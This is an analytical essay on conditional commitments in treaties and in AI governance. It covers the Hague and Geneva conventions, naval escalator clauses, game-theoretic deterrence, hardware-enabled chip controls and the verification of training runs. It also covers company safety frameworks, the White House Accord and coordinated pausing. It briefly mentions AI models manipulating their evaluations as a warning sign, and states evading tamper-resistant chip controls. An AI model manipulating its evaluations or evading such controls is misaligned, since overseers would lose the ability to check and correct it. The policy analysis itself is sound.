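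How quickly cheating must be detected depends on how much a country gains before it is caught. In the ten-country game with yearly payoffs, a country that keeps its word gets 130 over twenty years. A country that cheats gets 9 a year until the others notice and stop, so it comes out ahead only if its cheating stays hidden for more than fourteen years. Even slow inspections would be good enough in that game. Detection must be faster in an arms race, because a state that secretly builds weapons for a year still has them after the others find out.

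### A clause that any small belligerent could trigger

The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 on land warfare protected prisoners and civilians, but both had what lawyers call a general participation clause. The 1907 rules applied only between parties, and only if every state fighting in the war was a party. The 1899 rules stopped applying as soon as a state that was not a party joined either side. The Geneva Convention of 1906 on wounded soldiers had a similar clause, Article 24, which *The ICRC in the First World War* (2016) quotes.

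The clause had a reasonable purpose, since an army may not want to be bound by rules that its enemy's allies can ignore. But it applied however minor the outsider was. Serbia and Montenegro had signed the 1907 convention but not ratified it, so when the First World War began, the convention did not formally bind even Germany and France towards each other, although both had ratified it.

Governments mostly kept citing the rules anyway, often to accuse their enemies of breaking them. The 1907 text largely repeated the 1899 one, and the historian Isabel Hull concludes that the older convention stayed in effect throughout the war. This was less clear at the time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published an interpretation in July 1917 and revised it in January 1918. In December 1918, a month after the armistice, the American legation in Berne was still relying on Article 24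 in a letter to the ICRC. Experts took years to check the condition, although doing so should have required only a list of belligerents and a list of parties.

In 1929 governments revised the convention on the wounded and added one on prisoners of war. Under both, the rules still bound the belligerents that were parties even if another belligerent was not. The world war had shown how many states could be drawn into one conflict, and under the old clause any one of them could have deprived all the others' soldiers of protection by not being a party.

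Because of this change, the convention on prisoners continued to cover British and American prisoners in the Second World War, even though the Soviet Union had not joined it. Under the old clause, the Soviet Union's entry into the war would have released Germany and Britain from their obligations to each other. Most British and American prisoners survived, but more than three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity. The German government used the Soviet Union's absence from the convention as a pretext for their treatment. Its own military intelligence service objected in 1941 that customary law still protected Soviet prisoners, but the high command overruled the objection.

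### Release towards one enemy

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but let states keep making and storing them. Its parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that this wording makes the protocol a contract. A state could use gas against an enemy that had not joined, or against one that had used it first.

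Many governments spelled this out in reservations. Britain and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol bound them only towards other parties, and would stop binding them towards any enemy if its forces or its allies' forces broke it. When the United States ratified in 1975, it reserved a right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not bacteriological ones.

These reservations released much less than the Hague clause did. Montenegro's staying outside, for example, would not have affected the obligations between Britain and Germany. The reference to allies made the release wider than it first appears, because in a war between coalitions one member's gas attack could expose all its partners to gas attacks in return. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce threats from weapons of mass destruction, the reservations and the protocol's contractual character made the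 protocol a no-first-use agreement.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol has no verification mechanism, so each government decided for itself, perhaps in the middle of a battle, whether its enemy had used gas. The United Nations did not set up a procedure for its Secretary-General to investigate such allegations until 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War.

The right to retaliate was also useless to a state without chemical weapons. Italy began using mustard gas in Ethiopia in December 1935, though both countries were parties to the treaty. The breach released Ethiopia from its promise, but Ethiopia had no gas. Germany and Britain both had large stocks in the Second World War and never used them against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably helped deter them, although it could have done so without a treaty.

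Later treaties dropped this form of release. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, each state promises "never under any circumstances" to develop or stockpile the weapons, whatever others do. The 1993 convention also explicitly bans the use of chemical weapons. Zanders reports that most parties have withdrawn their reservations to the 1925 protocol to avoid contradicting that promise. A state that has destroyed its chemical weapons must respond to a breach in some other way, such as with conventional force or sanctions.

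General treaty law makes a similar distinction. A serious breach can normally entitle other parties to suspend a treaty, but Article 60 of the Vienna Convention makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people. Without this exception, prisoners and civilians would suffer for their government's breach. The case for release is stronger for arms limits, because a state that keeps to them while its rival cheats may lose a war.

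### An escalator for warships

Under the 1922 treaty on battleships, any of the five powers could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed a more limited release. Three of the five, the United States, Britain and Japan, accepted limits on their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not, and Britain worried about what they might build.

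Article 21, known as the escalator clause, dealt with this worry. If one of the three believed that an outside power's warship building materially affected its security, it could notify the other two of how much extra tonnage it needed, in which class of ship, and why. It could then exceed its limit by that amount. The other two could increase their tonnage in the same class proportionately, and all other limits stayed in place.

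The worried government decided for itself whether a threat existed, without any outside body having to agree, and could act as soon as it had given notice. This made the clause quick to use but also open to abuse. The main restraint was that if a government asked for more ships, its two partners would get more as well.

Britain used the clause in 1936, a few months before the treaty expired, to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States claimed a matching amount. The clause served this limited purpose, but it did not address the bigger threat, which came from Japan, a party to the treaty that wanted equality with the other two. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was ending the battleship treaty, and it let the London limits expire two years later.

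A new treaty between the United States, Britain and France in 1936 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and again allowed the parties to go higher if an outsider did. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building anything larger. Japan refused to say, and they treated the refusal as sufficient evidence. In June they raised their limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons, so the three governments were right that Japan was exceeding the old limit but misjudged by how much. Releasing parties in proportion to a breach requires better information than releasing them completely, because they must know how large the breach is as well as whether it occurred.

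### How much one breach should release

Suppose all the countries in the ten-country game are acting and each gets 6.5. If one then stops, the other nine could carry on, reduce their own effort, or abandon the agreement.

| Response of the other nine | Defector gets | Each of the nine gets | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 9 | 5.5 | Cannot deter |
| Each cuts its effort by a ninth | 8 | 4.9 | Cannot deter |
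| Each cuts its effort by 30% | 6.3 | 3.85 | 93% |
| All stop | 0 | 0 | 28% |

In the second row, the nine together withdraw exactly as much effort as the defector did. The defector still gains 1.5, although this response seems fair. To make defection unprofitable, each of the nine has to cut its effort by more than 28 per cent, so that together they withdraw two and a half times as much as the defector.

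A 30 per cent cut is enough to deter defection if a defector is almost certain to be caught. If inspectors miss one breach in five, only a harsher response will deter it. But a harsher response does more damage when inspectors wrongly accuse a country. The group then loses about 18 of its 65 units if the other nine cut by 30 per cent, and all 65 if everyone stops. A complete stop is also less believable, since the nine would each give up 5.5 units to punish one country.

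Better inspection therefore allows milder penalties. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, applies similar reasoning to the two leading AI powers. She argues that perfect verification is impossible and that an agreement should make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that compliance is rational.

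Release clauses can be proportionate in AI too, and some companies' policies let them loosen particular safeguards if a rival operates without them. But a matching response depends on the parties being able to restore the earlier balance. This is roughly possible with destroyers, although it may not be with AI if the cheating party uses its head start to get further ahead.

### A race with a secret head start

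*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models that danger. The paper is about a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing. The device could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop the chip from doing what an agreement forbade.

They imagine two rival powers that have agreed on limits. Each can keep to them or secretly cheat. Once one discovers that the other has cheated, the agreement collapses and both race without restrictions. The model has four terms:

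- *U(C)* is the value to each power of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race, compared with cooperation.
- *P(doom)* is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both.
- *P(W | D)* is the probability that a power wins if it is the first to defect and the race does not end in catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Cooperation is stable if cheating is worth less than 1 to either power:

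*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W | D)* < 1

Suppose winning is worth 1.5, keeping the agreement is worth 1, and an uncontrolled race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the first to defect has a 60 per cent chance of winning, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.81, so both powers do better to keep the agreement. Defecting becomes the better choice only when that chance of winning exceeds about 74 per cent. Quick detection lowers it towards 50 per cent, because the other side can respond before it falls far behind.

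The figure of 1.5 is a judgement about how ambitious governments are. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state that valued every extra bit of territory and resources equally might value winning at between 2 and 10, while a state content with what it has might value it at about 1. For the risk of catastrophe, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10 per cent because the researchers' estimates allowed for possible cooperation between countries.

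The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, the break-even chance falls from 74 to 56 per cent, so even a small head start would make cheating worthwhile. But a sufficiently dangerous race should deter even a power that is certain of winning. By Aarne and Petrie's own inequality, this happens once *P(doom)* exceeds 1 − 1/*U(W)*, though they mistakenly give the threshold as 1/*U(W)*. If winning is worth 4, the risk has to exceed 75 per cent, not 25.

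The same inequality can show whether a power that is already ahead would join. Its chance of winning without an agreement replaces *P(W | D)*. Aarne and Petrie say that a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join, given plausible values, but with the values in their own example it would not.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe in a race | Value of racing to the leader | Does it join? |
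|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | No |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | Yes |
| 1.3 | 10% | 0.94 | Yes |
| 2 | 10% | 1.44 | No |
| 2 | 40% | 0.96 | Yes |

If winning is worth 1.5, the leader joins only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 17 per cent. The weaker power could also make concessions. In the first row, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and only 0.27 to its rival, which has a 20 per cent chance of winning. An equal agreement would give each 1. The rival could more than make up the leader's shortfall by giving up an eighth of its gain from the agreement, provided the concession is worth about as much to the leader as to the rival.

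Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that assuming losing is as bad as extinction makes cooperation look more stable than it is. A defeated government would usually rather live under a rival than see everyone die. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the break-even chance in the first example falls modestly, from 74 to 68 per cent. Governments could also disagree about every number in the model, and a leader who thinks the risk is 5 per cent will not join just because a rival thinks it is 30 per cent.

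Chips that enforce the rules would change what happens after a breach. If the chips only report how they are used, both powers keep large amounts of computing power they can turn to forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapses. If the chips block forbidden work, cheating is harder, but a state that finds a way around the block may gain a larger lead because its rival's chips are still blocked.

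Most treaties release their parties when cooperation breaks down, but an agreement enforced through chips could restrict them further. In one design, the rules loaded onto each chip expire unless the leading states sign an update, so a failed negotiation would shut the chips down. A state that had secretly removed these controls from its own chips could then disable its rival's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority of the signing states could extend the old rules, or that chips could fall back on basic rules that still allowed ordinary uses.

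### Ending an agreement that has worked

Parties also need a way to end restraint once the reason for it is gone. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines that China and NATO members have capped the computing power anyone may use to train a model, while some weaker states have not joined. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specified an achievement that would end it and that they mostly regulated how a dissatisfied state could leave.

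Finke rates several possible conditions for raising the cap. Accuracy here means how well a condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verifying |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High |
| No incidents of harm from AI | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events, as claimed by one state | Low | Low |

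Somebody who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident, and a few years without incidents under restrictions are weak evidence of what would happen without them. Progress in preparedness is closer to what matters, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. If governments had not agreed on them by the end of that period, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

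Finke thinks the closest precedent may be the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. The treaty limited long-range nuclear forces and included detailed inspection provisions.

| | START | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 15 years | 5 years |
| Extension | 5 years | 2 years |
| Notice of withdrawal | 6 months | 4 months |
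| Ground for withdrawal | Extraordinary events that jeopardise a state's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |

The notice is shorter because an outsider could catch up quickly. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and Finke wants signatories to be able to leave before an outsider overtakes them. But a signatory could also use the clause against its partners, who would have only four months to prepare for a race.

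The five-year limit has a weakness similar to the one in the fisheries agreement. A government that wants to resume development can reject every condition the new organisation proposes, refuse an extension, and wait for the cap to lapse. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the conditions if unanimity looked too unlikely. A government could then use this tactic only if it belonged to that group.

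A state may also suspend its participation in a treaty instead of using the exit clause. New START, the successor to START signed in 2010, allowed withdrawal on three months' notice. In 2023 Russia instead announced that it was suspending its participation and accused the United States of not complying. The treaty has since expired.

### What inspectors could see

START limited objects that each side could count. In its June essay, Anthropic compares verifying restraint in AI with verifying missile silos. A silo stays in place, can be photographed by satellite, and has only one use. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but its chips can train a new model and answer customers' questions on the same day, and the building looks the same from above whichever they are doing.

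*Computing capacity* is the easiest thing to check because few factories can make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a big power station produces. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, powerful chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would look for anything missing from it. Inspectors would also test a random sample of new devices, perhaps one in a thousand, for tampering. How well this sampling works depends on how many devices a cheater needs.

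| Devices with hidden tampering | Chance that at least one is in the sample | What the cheat might do with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Copy a finished model out of the system |
| 100 | 10% | Modify or run a model against the rules |
| 1,000 | 63% | Run it on a larger scale |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | Train a large new model |

The right-hand column is only a rough guide, but the order is clear. Sampling is good at catching a large secret training programme but poor at catching the theft of an existing model. It also covers only new devices, so governments would have to track or retire the powerful chips they already own, and they would have to trust the device itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could guard against hidden weaknesses by each building a processor to the same specification, with the chip locking if the two processors gave different results.

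*Training runs* are harder to check, because inspectors must find out what the chips were doing. Two surveys from 2025 give cautious grounds for hope. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways of checking, from security features in chips to programmes for whistleblowers, though many of the technologies still had to be built or tested. Governments could therefore check large, declared data centres fairly soon if they accepted intrusive visits, but they would have less assurance about undeclared ones.

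Even a perfectly verified cap on computing power would not stop AI progress. Finke notes that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained under the cap. The cap would have to fall over time to hold capabilities steady, and each reduction would bring smaller and less visible data centres under the rules.

*Automated research*, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, is the hardest of the three to verify. It can run on the same chips as an ordinary commercial service, and its product may be an improved algorithm that fits in a small file. Inspectors would probably need to read the models' inputs and outputs to tell it apart from other work, and developers guard these as trade secrets.

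This is awkward for proposals that use automated research as a trigger. Wagman wants Washington and Beijing to agree on early warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause in specified work before a dangerous capability arrives. These signs include rapid growth in the research that AI does on its own, attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual increases in computing use. Outsiders have some chance of detecting the increases in computing use, but they would depend largely on the developer's records for the other two. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, who could examine these records, but Wagman points out that this does not solve the problem between rival states. Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on an evaluator whom an American company had let in.

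A developer could therefore stop its large training runs, open its data centres to visitors and pass every check on its chips, while still using thousands of copies of its existing model to look for better ways to train the next one.

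## Conditional commitments by AI companies

Several AI companies have promised restraint that depends, openly or in practice, on what their rivals do. Few of these promises come with inspections to show whether the rivals are doing their part. Five questions help judge each promise: who else must act, who verifies it, by when, what the company does meanwhile, and what a party would lose by refusing.

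| Commitment | Who else must act | Who verifies | By when | Meanwhile | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Nobody, but a pause depends on Anthropic's lead | Anthropic | No date | Anthropic reports on risks and safety plans | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Rivals must keep comparable safeguards, or OpenAI may loosen its own | OpenAI | No date | OpenAI keeps its safeguards | OpenAI may follow suit |
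| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Other developers, not named | Google DeepMind | No date | Google DeepMind applies its own rules | Google DeepMind may do less |
| Anthropic's statement on a pause, June 2026 | Developers at or near the frontier | Systems that do not exist yet | No date | Development continues | None |
| Evaluators inside the company, September 2026 | Nobody | The evaluators | Already begun | Development continues | Bad publicity |
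| White House Accord, September 2026 | All six signatories | Outside auditors and board committees | Dates set on 3 December | Each company follows its own policy | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's training delay and waiting period, November 2026 | Nobody | Anthropic | January at the earliest; 14 days per model | Smaller-scale research continues | None |
| OpenAI's proposal for common limits, November 2026 | Other leading developers | Undecided | No date | OpenAI publishes one measure of its progress | None |

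For each commitment in the table, a rival that refuses to join loses almost nothing. The Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, but none of these commitments includes a similar penalty.

### Safety frameworks that allow for rivals

A safety framework is a company's own policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what precautions it will take when a model has them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a promise to stop training, which the company dropped in February 2026. According to press reports, the version in force since then means Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

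That condition limits how long a pause can last. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead and regards three months as a significant lead. It can pause for two months, until its lead shrinks to three, and then it resumes. Its rival never pauses, because it was never ahead. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one of them would be pausing at any time. The rule may also seldom apply. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

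Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

The reasoning is sound for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to give the same help. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because one company's uncontrolled system doesn't make another company's system any safer to run. The clause also lets the least careful developer set the level for the rest. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI was at 8 when a rival released a model at 4, OpenAI and every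 other company with the same clause could go down to 5, while the rival would gain no reason to move up from 4.

Google DeepMind took a broader position in its framework of February 2025. It argued that precautions lose much of their social value unless the whole field applies them, and warned that it might not adopt them unless others adopted similar ones. It didn't say which others, or how many, so a rival can't tell what it would have to do for Google DeepMind to adopt the precautions. Governments had the same problem with Europe's condition of "comparable" emission cuts, because they couldn't tell what "comparable" meant.

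Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and its reviewers largely share its worries. Still, the ten-country game would predict that all four competitors would retreat, because each had promised to bear a burden alone and that burden was getting closer.

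### A forecast and a letter

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did so, but it did not define which companies that included. If six companies counted and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing, all six would agree only 53 per cent of the time. With ten companies, the chance would be 35 per cent. A company that seriously wanted the condition met would say which rivals had to join.

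The June statement is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's November essay, which rejected a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, would like him to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. This is like asking the hockey players what they would do if the league made everyone wear helmets. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause. Only the first, that authoritarian states might build AI before democracies do, would disappear if those states joined. The other two are that AI brings great benefits and that companies can build it safely. If those two are enough to reject a pause, Anthropic wouldn't want to pause even if rivals fully met its condition. Anthropic might reply that the June statement also covered slowing down, which Amodei does support.

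The following month, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,171 signatures in an early copy. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress until no one could understand or control the results, and that competitive pressure kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that research.

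The signatories did not promise to do anything themselves, so the letter is not a commitment of any kind. Its value lies in who signed it, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

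John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. This would be enough if each company were willing to act as soon as it could count on the others, as the countries that wanted to eradicate smallpox were, but not if a company would gain by carrying on while the rest slow down. We can't tell from the statement which situation the companies are in, since they could sign it without giving anything up in either case. Schulman added that laboratories should start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

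### One step alone, the next together

Amodei took up the letter's phrase two months later. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps and states which of them depend on what others do.

1. Each frontier company lets independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. They check whether it follows its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this alone and asked governments to require it of the rest.
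2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some forms of this would need government support because they were "legally challenging".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The order makes sense because a company can admit evaluators without waiting for others, and it loses little by doing so. Once several companies have evaluators, each has some evidence of whether the others are keeping a joint limit, which was missing according to the June statement. Amodei did not insist that the steps strictly follow this order.

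Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would match the first step. This is the clearest case so far of one AI company's unilateral move prompting another to join. But both companies have delivered less than they promised. Mowshowitz finds that they are letting evaluators in without giving them employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. Since the evaluators are supposed to verify everything else, limiting their access weakens every later step.

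Amodei has a theory of why rivals follow, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In terms of the ten-country game, the company that acts gets back part of its 3.5 as better staff. If it got back more than 2.5, it would act whatever the others did.

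This approach probably works for practices that are visible and fairly cheap, such as hosting evaluators. It is less likely to work for slowing down, because ambitious researchers and investors may prefer a company that is winning. Amodei also accepts that being ahead makes the approach more powerful but speeds up the whole field.

### Six weeks, 14 days and a law

In November, Amodei shifted to arguing that voluntary measures were insufficient and that only a law could bring about broad compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Fauchet (2026) makes the same point in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*: "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them." Companies covered by a law do not need to make their commitments conditional on one another, since none has to wait for the others to agree.

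Amodei wants a federal law with five elements:

- *Risk assessments* before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release.
- *Mandatory testing* by government agencies or organisations they license, with power to block a dangerous model.
- *Embedded evaluators* at every frontier company.
- *A waiting period* of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build the next one.
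- *Pacing*, which means blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

This goes well beyond what Anthropic had asked for in June, because the waiting period and the thresholds would slow a developer down. *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for published tests, regular risk reports and independent evaluation, which would let outsiders see what a developer was doing.

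Anthropic has begun parts of the list on its own. It delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January to allow time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and the company says more than 100 others will follow. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei says it will make up for some of the lost time.

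Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it would be almost half of a three-month lead. It looks smaller relative to Anthropic's pace of improvement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if the company lost six full weeks of progress out of a year, it would still advance nearly 1.8 times as fast as the year before.

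The waiting period could matter more in the long run. Anthropic has adopted a trial version of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. It is meant to stop recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build its successor, from running faster than people can follow. How much a wait slows that cycle depends on how long a company takes to build each model. The table covers the case in which each model has to wait before it can help build the next.

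| Time to build the next model | New models a year with no wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

While a model takes four months to build, a 14-day wait makes little difference. If AI cut the building time to ten days, the same wait would more than halve the number of models, and a 90-day wait would limit the number to about four a year however fast building became. The rule therefore slows development little now and would slow it most in the situation Amodei fears, which may make it easier for rivals to accept early. In practice the slowdown would be smaller than in the table, because a company could keep using its older models during the wait.

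A company with a lead of a few months would lose most or all of it by waiting 90 days alone. If its close rivals all waited too, their order would hardly change. This is a good reason for Anthropic to wait 14 days voluntarily and ask for a law requiring the rest. But Anthropic has not promised to wait 60 days if OpenAI and Google do. Such an offer would be a conditional commitment, and it would show whether Anthropic stops at 14 days because it fears losing ground to rivals or because that is the most it is willing to do.

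The prospects for a law are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders have called for a bill, but the White House may not welcome one, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in July. It would require frontier companies to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review, but it would not impose a waiting period. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the bill's sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November.

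Some critics want more than Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". An American law of either kind would not bind foreign developers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may still be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

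### OpenAI's offer of common limits

A few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and said these limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

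Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control. They called on other leading developers to make the same commitment, but did not make their own conditional on others joining. The common standards do depend on other developers, and the proposal doesn't specify how many must accept them before OpenAI applies them to itself.

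OpenAI wants common standards for a reason close to the problem of assurance. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. It had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and said this came at a "real competitive cost". Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that the company wants standards that let developers be cautious without falling behind.

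OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to show where each developer stands. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. This is a useful small step because rivals can see the figures and respond with their own.

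Before using perplexity as a condition, companies would have to agree on which text to test and how to divide it into pieces, because both affect the result. A model that has seen the test text in training will score too well. Later training can also make a model much better at tasks such as programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and a threshold based on perplexity alone would not reflect that improvement. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

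The offer grew out of a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring they must have in place before crossing each threshold. His thresholds resemble Amodei's fifth principle. The two companies now want much the same rule, but Amodei wants Congress to impose it, while OpenAI has addressed its proposal to other developers.

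### Six signatures on one day

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Since all six signed together, none had to commit before the others. Common dates for carrying out the promises followed on 3 December, so no company has to act before the others either.

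Companies that sign together can still back out later. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no law directly enforces it. A company that breaks it keeps whatever it gains, like the tenth country that refuses after nine have acted. American law may enforce it a little, indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers about their practices, and shareholders of a listed company can sue over misleading statements. Both depend on someone discovering the breach, and a company can avoid both by openly announcing that it has changed its policy.

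Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public in danger, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On this view safety is a weakest-link good, which is only partly right. If, for illustration, each of six careless companies had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 26 per cent. That chance would fall to about 23 per cent if one company made itself completely safe, and to 5 per cent if five did. One careless company is enough to leave the public in danger, but each company that takes care reduces the danger whatever the others do, so the accord is worth having even if one signatory ignores it.

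### Two designs with a threshold

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a more demanding scheme called coordinated pausing. If one developer's model fails a test, the others pause too. They resume work only when they have studied the dangerous capability, put precautions in place and met agreed safety thresholds.

When a company pledges on its own to stop if it finds signs of danger, its rivals can carry on after it stops, so it has a reason not to look very hard. Coordinated pausing removes much of that reason because the rivals stop too. But it gives the rivals a new reason to dispute the finding, since they would be giving up months of work because of another company's test. A company that had fallen behind might also be tempted to report a problem in order to stop the leaders, so someone neutral has to judge the tests.

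Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ in what makes a developer stop.

| Version | Why a developer would pause |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure |
| Agreement among developers | A promise to one another |
| Shared auditor | A contract with the auditor that tests all their models |
| Law | Legal penalties |

The shared auditor addresses the problem of disputed tests, but only the law applies to developers that never agreed to take part. Today's arrangements are somewhere between the first version and the second.

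A May 2026 proposal relies on commitments from individual researchers instead of companies. Researchers would pledge to stop work once enough researchers at each company had made the same pledge. Until then they would keep working, so nobody would risk their career for a protest that fails. This is an assurance contract in which people pledge to withhold their labour instead of pledging money.

It is important that the threshold applies at *each* company. Suppose five companies employ equal numbers of researchers, and 40 per cent pledge at four of them but only 10 per cent at the fifth. Overall 34 per cent have pledged, so a single threshold of 30 per cent would start the stoppage, and the fifth company would lose 10 per cent of its researchers while its rivals lost 40 per cent. With a threshold of 30 per cent at each company, nobody would stop. This protects researchers from handing the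 lead to the least cautious company, but it also gives that company's staff a veto. A company's managers could prevent a stoppage everywhere just by hiring people who wouldn't pledge.

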